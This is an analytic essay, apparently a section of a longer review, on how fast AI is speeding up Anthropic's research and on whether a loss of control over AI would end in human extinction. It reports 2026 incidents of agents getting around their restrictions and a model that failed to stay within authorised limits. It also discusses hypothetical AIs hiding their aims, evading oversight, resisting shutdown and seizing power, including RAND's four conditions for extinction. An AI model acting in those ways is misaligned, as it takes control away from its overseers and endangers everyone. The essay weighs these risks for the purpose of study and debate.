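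In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share was 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" refers to a level of automation that Anthropic calls AL4, at which people still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. The index doesn't measure how fast the work goes, and the tasks Claude leads could be the least important ones.

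Tom's Hardware pointed out that the June figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic had filed to go public days earlier.

### From faster workers to faster progress

In July, researchers at METR estimated what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's total output. In the simplest version of their model, if coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, and AI multiplies the amount of code by M, then

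gain in output = M^β

With β at one half and M at 8, output rises by a factor of 2.83. More flexible versions of the formula gave factors between 2.33 and 2.91. All of these estimates assume that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, M is really 4 and output only doubles.

Asking people how much AI helps them is no more reliable. Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a March poll of 130 research staff about Mythos Preview, and the company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. In METR's May survey, technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4 to 2 times gain in the value of their work, apparently because AI saves them the most time on their least valuable tasks.

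METR has also run trials, which don't rely on developers' own estimates of their speed. In early 2025, open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later study, returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both later results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks AI probably was speeding these developers up by late 2025, and that the true gain may be much larger than measured, because the developers and tasks that AI helped most tended to drop out of the experiment. Much more capable models have come out since, so these trials give more reason to distrust surveys than to doubt a speed-up in late 2026.

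Even an exact productivity figure would not show how fast AI is improving. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that when AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast, overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the staff's work at an AI company, and the staff's work is only one input to better algorithms, alongside compute for experiments. Better algorithms in turn account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress, and the rest comes from spending more on chips and data.

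Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that an AI company's staff would have to work about five times as fast for its progress to double. Redwood understands the forecasters at the AI Futures Project to put the figure at about eight times. Anthropic has said that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it has observed, which Redwood takes to mean about 40 times and finds very hard to believe. These estimates differ so much that a company that knew its staff were working ten times as fast could conclude either that its progress had more than doubled or that it had barely changed.

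### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better approach would be to measure the pace of progress directly and then ask what caused it. METR tried to do this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on staff numbers, training compute and benchmark scores. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

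The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025, and found that their scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence it can't publish. In the conclusions that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the rate it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to benchmark.

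The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for doubts about the method. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

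No such doubling appears in the public record, where the best score on Epoch AI's index has kept rising at about 14 points a year. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because Epoch tracks the best model from any company, and a company that is catching up with others can speed up without affecting the best score. METR also counted models that the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Adding new internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the system card, or technical document, for Claude Haiku 5.5. Much of the evidence for an acceleration therefore comes from a few recent models that only insiders can test.

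Another difficulty is that models now score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. A test that nearly every new model passes can't measure how much better each one is than the last.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though it calls this figure very uncertain. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from a faster increase in Anthropic's training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation. But it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

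Even if both of METR's central figures are right, AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast. On those figures, Anthropic now improves its models at twice the old rate, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2 times the old one, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

That is close to what Anthropic had already reported. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of pace that it could attribute to AI, and Mowshowitz says the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. So METR and Anthropic disagree less than the headlines imply. But the calculation assumes that Anthropic's progress would have continued at a steady rate without AI. If good ideas are getting harder to find, as Thorstad argues, progress without AI might have slowed, and AI would account for more of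 the progress Anthropic made.

Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regards this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. METR had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing among other things the small sample, the survey's framing, and people's difficulty judging their own speed.

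METR did not expect to find a doubling. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's summary, includes METR's reasons why a marked acceleration would be surprising. Given diminishing returns and a heavy dependence on compute, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to make a difference. METR also says its team still disagrees about the evidence. Researchers with these doubts seem unlikely to have settled on a doubling just because Anthropic's staff were enthusiastic.

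### The evidence nobody else can see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Economists need this information to estimate r. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

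Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable concern if the worry is that AI is advancing too quickly, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same explanation.

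METR disclosed some weaknesses in the arrangement. One planned check was of how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and improving its models, but Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached a conclusion. A member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

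In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the commentator Markus Brinsa objects that Anthropic described the speed-up differently in public and in private. He reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same risk report, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

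Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The wording mattered because Anthropic has promised to treat a large enough acceleration as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

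### Can AI do the research by itself?

So far, AI has sped up research mainly by helping people. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" and thought such contributions might come soon.

Anthropic gave a team of its Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap each attempt closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules,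 and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Agents did much worse without a score to aim at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions, six days and $3,000 of credit to spend on AI models. Human researchers had already worked on the questions but had not published their results, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering and wrote a paper on each question, but the human researchers rejected both papers.

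Two papers are a very small sample, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced. Still, the result fits Anthropic's account of what Claude lacks. If an agent can do the engineering but can't tell whether its conclusions are worth publishing, a person has to make that judgment. A company can use a thousand such agents to test its researchers' ideas, but it can't yet leave the research to them.

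A speed-up leads to a runaway only if the feedback sustains itself. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger for that to happen. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that it would have to be about two to four times stronger. These calculations came before METR's report, but a doubling of pace doesn't refute them. Automation can bring a temporary burst of progress even when the feedback is too weak to sustain itself (r below 1), so the first year would look much the same whether or not a runaway followed.

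### Who changed their minds?

In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 8 per cent. Both groups were asked about "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. METR's later finding is about Anthropic's benchmark scores, so it doesn't settle the question. But it makes these forecasts look low, because Anthropic seems to have gone much of the way to a threefold speedup in about a year.

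Some forecasters who follow AI closely had also expected a smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Earlier in the year, the writer Benjamin Todd was more cautious, writing in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't keep up, might explain it. METR's finding about compute makes that explanation much weaker. After the report, Todd noted that if the trend in Anthropic's own data continued, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all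 of it by the end of that year.

Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He changed his view only slightly, because he had already expected the acceleration. He thinks anyone surprised by the report had been making a mistake.

These extrapolations are weak evidence about the last stage of automating AI research. The share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, but it can't go above 100 per cent, and the remaining tasks will tend to be the hardest to automate. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment, and says it is not confident in its view. A sceptic could accept every number in the public report and still expect the acceleration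 to level off, because none of them is evidence that AI does well at research that is hard to check.

### What would tell the two sides apart?

The unreleased models could provide an early test. Once Anthropic releases them, or successors at least as capable, Epoch and others can score them on public benchmarks. If the acceleration is as large as METR thinks and other companies are speeding up too, the best score on Epoch's index should soon rise much faster than 14 points a year. If the score keeps rising at that rate, either Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or its internal index overstated its progress.

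The pace over the next year or two will be more informative than the doubling. A self-sustaining loop should make each year of research produce more progress than the last, even if the company adds staff and chips no faster than before. If Anthropic again makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace in 2027, the feedback will not have grown stronger, even though the models will have improved. Sceptics will need a new explanation for the acceleration if it makes four years' worth.

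Companies could also replace METR's 80 per cent guess with an experiment. They could randomly assign research projects to teams using either the newest model or the one from six months earlier, then have people who don't know which model was used judge the results. This would avoid the main problem with METR's trials, because nobody would have to work without AI. It would also show how much each new model adds to research, which is what the feedback depends on.

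Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' test with each new model would show whether AI is learning to choose and judge research, not just carry it out. The test needs many more than two questions and reviewers who don't know whether a person or an AI wrote each paper. If experts start accepting AI-written papers about as often as papers by people, the strongest remaining reason to expect a plateau will be a shortage of compute. Companies would see that shortage in their own records as a growing queue of AI-designed experiments waiting for chips.

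## Is extinction the likely outcome if control is lost?

Suppose AI research keeps accelerating until some system is too capable for anyone to correct or switch off. Premise 7 is that everyone then dies. This is a separate claim from the loss of control, because a species can lose control of its future without dying out. Chimpanzees, for example, have long had little control over their future, and they are endangered but not extinct.

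Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes. In extinction, no human is left alive. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people lose all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, though they might live comfortably. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs its own explanation, because people live in many places and conditions, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

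### Why expect everyone to die?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have several reasons to kill us or let us die. People could cause it trouble, above all by building a second superintelligence with a different goal. Its factories and power stations could multiply until their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, it could also want the matter and energy that people need to survive.

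The worry about rivals gives an AI a reason to act early, but not necessarily to kill people, since it could take away their computer chips instead. The argument from side effects seems stronger because it doesn't require the AI to make any decision about people. Humans have wiped out many species by clearing land for farms, usually without wanting them dead. But the argument requires the AI to keep expanding its industry on Earth, which is close to Gans's condition that the AI still has a use for the last unit of resources when it has all the others.

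Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, objects that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction. Nation states pursue their own interests over decades and often clash, yet we don't conclude that the strong ones will exterminate everyone else. Like Thorstad, Svarc also points out that wanting some power differs from wanting it however much it harms humanity.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whom Svarc was criticising, are sympathetic to this but doubt the comparison with states. They reply that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only if each side can seriously hurt the other, and people might have no way to threaten a superintelligence. They add that an AI whose makers constantly replace it and frustrate its goals would have more reason to fight than one in friendlier conditions.

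### Could an AI do it?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the research organisation RAND, examines whether an AI could kill every human, setting aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who led the work with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

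The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. It concluded that nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors. Engineered disease was a plausible threat, but even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle for an AI trying to cause extinction this way would be communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, though the team could not rule out extinction from deliberate and far more severe warming.

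Vermeer's overall verdict is that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to meet four conditions:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
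- It would have to keep going without people, because finishing the job would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that met all four, perhaps unintentionally. He supports research into AI safety but opposes stopping AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits.

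The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, thinks RAND set the wrong test. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it points out that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had taken control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and however slowly. The Observatory also sees no reason why an AI much cleverer than RAND's researchers would use only the three methods they considered.

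Both criticisms are fair. RAND's findings mostly concern a sudden attack on a world that can still resist, whereas premise 7 is about what happens after people have lost control. But the Observatory's argument makes the AI's motives more important. The Observatory writes that extinction could follow "if desired", and an AI that could do anything, with no time pressure, would not have to kill anyone. The first of RAND's conditions may also be too strict, because an AI could cause extinction without aiming for it, by destroying what people need to survive while pursuing another goal.

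The need to carry on without people is the most useful of the four conditions. Today's AI depends on people to make its chips, repair its data centres and maintain the grids that supply its electricity. An AI that killed its maintenance staff would soon stop working, so a cautious AI would have a strong reason to keep people alive until robots could do that work. That reason would then disappear, and companies are already trying to build such robots.

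### Why might it leave people alone?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) point out in *AI Survival Stories* that people could survive without a benevolent AI if the AI were indifferent in the right way. It might care only about obscure mathematical questions, or leave for space and never come back.

They then give reasons not to count on this. Even a mathematician's computers use energy and materials, and an AI with no interest in people could still resist their attempts to control it. Also, if an AI flew off into space, the company that built it would have nothing to sell, so it would keep building new ones until it had one that stayed and did what customers wanted. The harmless indifferent AIs would be gone, leaving those whose goals kept them involved with people.

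Leaving people alone would eventually require an AI to give up very little. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that gathered all the rest would lose almost nothing by letting people keep their share. An AI that valued human survival even slightly might therefore accept that loss, while one that placed no value on it would take even that small share. If Heylighen is right that language models absorb a mixture of values from human writing, a slight concern for people seems more likely than none.

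This consideration makes extinction less likely, but it has two weaknesses. An AI would give up little by sparing the Earth if it already had the solar system, but a great deal if it had only the Earth to build with. An AI with a faint concern for people might also act on it in ways we would hate. Cappelen and colleagues mention a future in which AIs keep humanity in a kind of wildlife refuge.

Trade is another hope, but it protects people only while they have something the AI can't easily replace or seize. Economists have long argued that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively best. But the argument doesn't guarantee that the weaker party can live on what it earns, and it holds only if the stronger one doesn't simply take what it wants. Suppose a worker makes goods worth 1 a day to the AI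 and lives on farmland that would be worth 5 a day to it under solar panels. The AI does better by taking the land.

These arguments make extinction a serious possibility after a loss of control, but they don't show that it is the usual result. Extinction follows fairly directly if the AI has an insatiable goal, no concern for people, and machines that can replace human labour. If any of those is missing, people might well survive under an AI's rule, though perhaps in very bad conditions.

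### Six steps to 5 per cent

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is one of the most careful attempts to put numbers on the whole argument. He broke the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
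| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a flawed version that people still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some flawed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

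He later revised his estimate upward, to the figure of more than 10 per cent that Bales and colleagues cite. It doesn't take drastic changes to get there. For example, if the first step rises to 95 per cent and the third to 55, with everything else the same, the total is just over 10 per cent. (These changes are an illustration, not his own account of why he moved.)

Carlsmith's list has no step for extinction. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys most of the value of humanity's future, which can happen even if people survive. If someone accepted his first five numbers and thought permanent disempowerment would lead to extinction half the time, they would put the chance of extinction at about 2.7 per cent. The list also doesn't mention self-improving AI or rapid takeoff.

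A common objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps produces a low number almost automatically. People are reluctant to give any uncertain claim more than 80 or 90 per cent, so each extra step lowers the total. They also forget to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith's fifth number is the probability that AI disempowers us once misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and the people in charge have failed to prevent it, not the probability from where we stand today. People in that world might be badly frightened and ready to act, or they might never have been able to act in time.

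A chain also covers only one route to extinction. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could be involved in killing everyone according to who intends the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. They point out that human survival requires preventing all five. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 per cent.

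Real routes to extinction are not independent, because a good safeguard may block several of them, and several may become possible in the same bad decade. Some of Critch and Tsimerman's routes, such as a state using AI to commit mass murder, also don't involve an unfriendly superintelligence. They add to the danger from AI but don't strengthen the argument about superintelligence. But the objection is right that the 5 per cent estimate covered only one kind of scenario.

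### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways humanity could survive AI. In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers prevent AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy us. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. Under *alignment*, powerful AI exists but its goals don't lead it to destroy us. Under *oversight*, people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy us.

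They treat these as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure. The table gives some of the positions they consider. Each layer's figure is its chance of success if the layers before it have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
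|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think that the strong optimist's position is unreasonable, and that the risk is at least 5 per cent. Even if there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the two plateaus happens, keeping the risk under 5 per cent requires a more than 75 per cent chance that alignment or oversight will work if neither does.

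Their main objection to relying on oversight is that small risks accumulate. A shutdown switch can fail, and a human supervisor can miss something. If the chance of a fatal lapse were one in a thousand each year, the chance of at least one such lapse over a thousand years would be about 63 per cent. They also expect periods when a new ability has appeared but the methods for controlling it have not caught up. And even if engineers made a powerful AI perfectly safe, they would be tempted to make the next one much more powerful but slightly less controllable.

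These figures are hard to compare with Carlsmith's. He asks about the years up to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. They also define destruction to include extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can't make meaningful choices. (They don't count an AI governing the world if it leaves people free in their private lives.) So even the pessimist's 66 per cent includes outcomes in which people survive.

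The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that a chain like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because it may omit routes to disaster, while a list of survival stories gives an upper bound, because it may omit ways to survive. He recommends using both methods, and if someone's lower bound exceeds their upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

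Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They argue that listing the obvious reasons a friend might skip your party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, usually covers most of the risk. That is plausible for parties because we have all been to them, but nobody has any experience with superintelligences. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on their paper, Grossi (2025) is also wary of what he calls "linear" models of risk.

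The moderate optimist's 6.25 per cent also depends on how many layers the list has. If we split oversight into monitoring by people and monitoring by other AIs, and give each a 50 per cent chance, the risk halves to about 3 per cent, although nothing in the world has changed. Carlsmith's method has the same defect. Calculations like these are useful for finding where two people disagree, but they aren't independent evidence that the risk is 5 per cent or 50.

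### Does the danger need an explosion?

None of these estimates depends on a single machine making itself vastly cleverer than us. Bales and colleagues describe two other ways for AIs to gain power. Because software is easy to copy, AIs with roughly human abilities could become numerous enough to be formidable if they cooperated. People might also hand over power voluntarily, for instance by letting AI control an army's drones.

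*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the second idea into a full account of how people could lose control without anyone taking it from them. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues write that the danger may come from several parts of society, "each individually moving away from human influence and control", a line quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

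These changes can reinforce each other. A company that replaces its staff with AI has more money for lobbying. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who want to restrain them. At every step, the people deciding could be acting sensibly from their own point of view, and the AIs could be doing just what they were told.

This account avoids several of the weaker premises, since it doesn't require an AI that pursues one goal consistently, preserves its goal, or improves itself. But it does assume that handing over tasks leads to a permanent loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may hand over tasks and still keep the right to make decisions and the ability to replace the system. Rich people, for example, delegate most of their affairs and remain in charge. The argument that the loss would be permanent relies on a chain of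 plausible incentives, and so far no one has observed such a loss.

It is even less clear whether gradual disempowerment would end in extinction. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues consider a future in which competition with AIs leaves people barely able to feed themselves. They ask why competition strong enough to push people down to subsistence would stop there. If it didn't, everyone could eventually die without any attack. People who still had votes or property when this began would presumably try to prevent it, and the argument needs an explanation of why they would fail.

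A world with many AIs might also be safer than a world with one. Dung describes a future with many powerful AIs, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can destroy humanity because the others would stop it. No human has destroyed humanity either, partly because each person is weak and large groups struggle to cooperate on such a project.

Cappelen and colleagues offer a simple model of how the number of superintelligences affects human survival. Suppose each AI has a 30 per cent chance of being aligned. If there is only one superintelligence, people have a 30 per cent chance of surviving. If there are many, about 30 per cent of them will be aligned, and if the AIs bargain instead of fighting, people will end up with about 30 per cent of the world's resources. Most of us would prefer that to a 30 per cent chance of survival. But the AIs might fight, a few misaligned ones might be enough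 to kill everyone, and alignment might make the aligned ones weaker.

The economist Noah Smith argued on his blog, Noahpinion, in November 2026 that the debate over an intelligence explosion matters less than it seems. He thinks that if an explosion is possible, it will happen, because governments could slow AI down but never stop it. Halving the rate of progress might delay the explosion from 2032 to 2037, and alignment research would fall behind once it began. Even without an explosion, he expects AI to become superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years at its present steady pace. In three years, without what anyone calls an explosion, AI has gone from failing at simple sums to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician.

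Smith's second point is good, because a system doesn't have to become superhuman overnight to be dangerous. Ruling out a runaway is therefore not enough to refute the fear. His first point is too fatalistic. Five years is a long time in a field this young, and the delay might be enough to find out whether alignment works, or to reach an agreement that looks impossible now. He also concedes that slowing down could help if progress remains steady. The speed of progress therefore matters, because people have the best chance of noticing and correcting a mistake when progress is steady.

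### Would there be a usable warning?

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure. Weaker systems could still provide warnings, and by 2026 there had been several, including the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that year's International AI Safety Report found that existing systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. So people had seen agents misbehave before those agents could cause a catastrophe, which is what a useful warning requires.

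Companies also reacted. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another agent got around its restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

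These events count against the assumption that nobody would notice or respond in time. Two leading AI companies accepted delays, and one of them gave up a product, because of what their own systems had done. But the responses were voluntary and mostly brief. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the big training run, and the next incident came less than three weeks later. Anthropic also kept training new models. The White House accord that six technology companies signed at the end of September has no legal force.

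Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an accident is likely to lead to a lasting ban only if it is big, AI is clearly responsible, and there is no easy fix. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 injured nobody but badly damaged the American nuclear industry, while cars kill more than a million people a year and hardly anyone proposes to ban them. AI was clearly responsible for the break-ins of 2026, but they killed no one, and it was easy to believe that better sandboxes (sealed environments for running software) would prevent the next one.

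Better safeguards can also prevent accidents that would have served as warnings. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety system had not stopped it. Nobody is alarmed, research continues, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. They recommend preparing to use accidents and near misses to win support for restrictions, but don't conclude that anyone should allow accidents to happen. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of the case for drastic action, "Right now, we don't have an emergency." By September 2026, he was calling on the whole industry to slow down.

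An AI clever enough to hide its aims until it could win would give no such warning. But there would still be a warning if a less capable predecessor had tried too early and got caught. A complete lack of warning is easiest to imagine if capability jumps from harmless to overwhelming in a few months. If capability rises over years, with many companies running many systems, some clumsy attempt seems likely to come first. Gradual disempowerment would be harder to detect, because it might never involve an accident, an attack or an AI that disobeyed anyone. Its warning signs would be ordinary economic and political news, such as a falling share of income going to workers, or governments that no longer needed their citizens' taxes.
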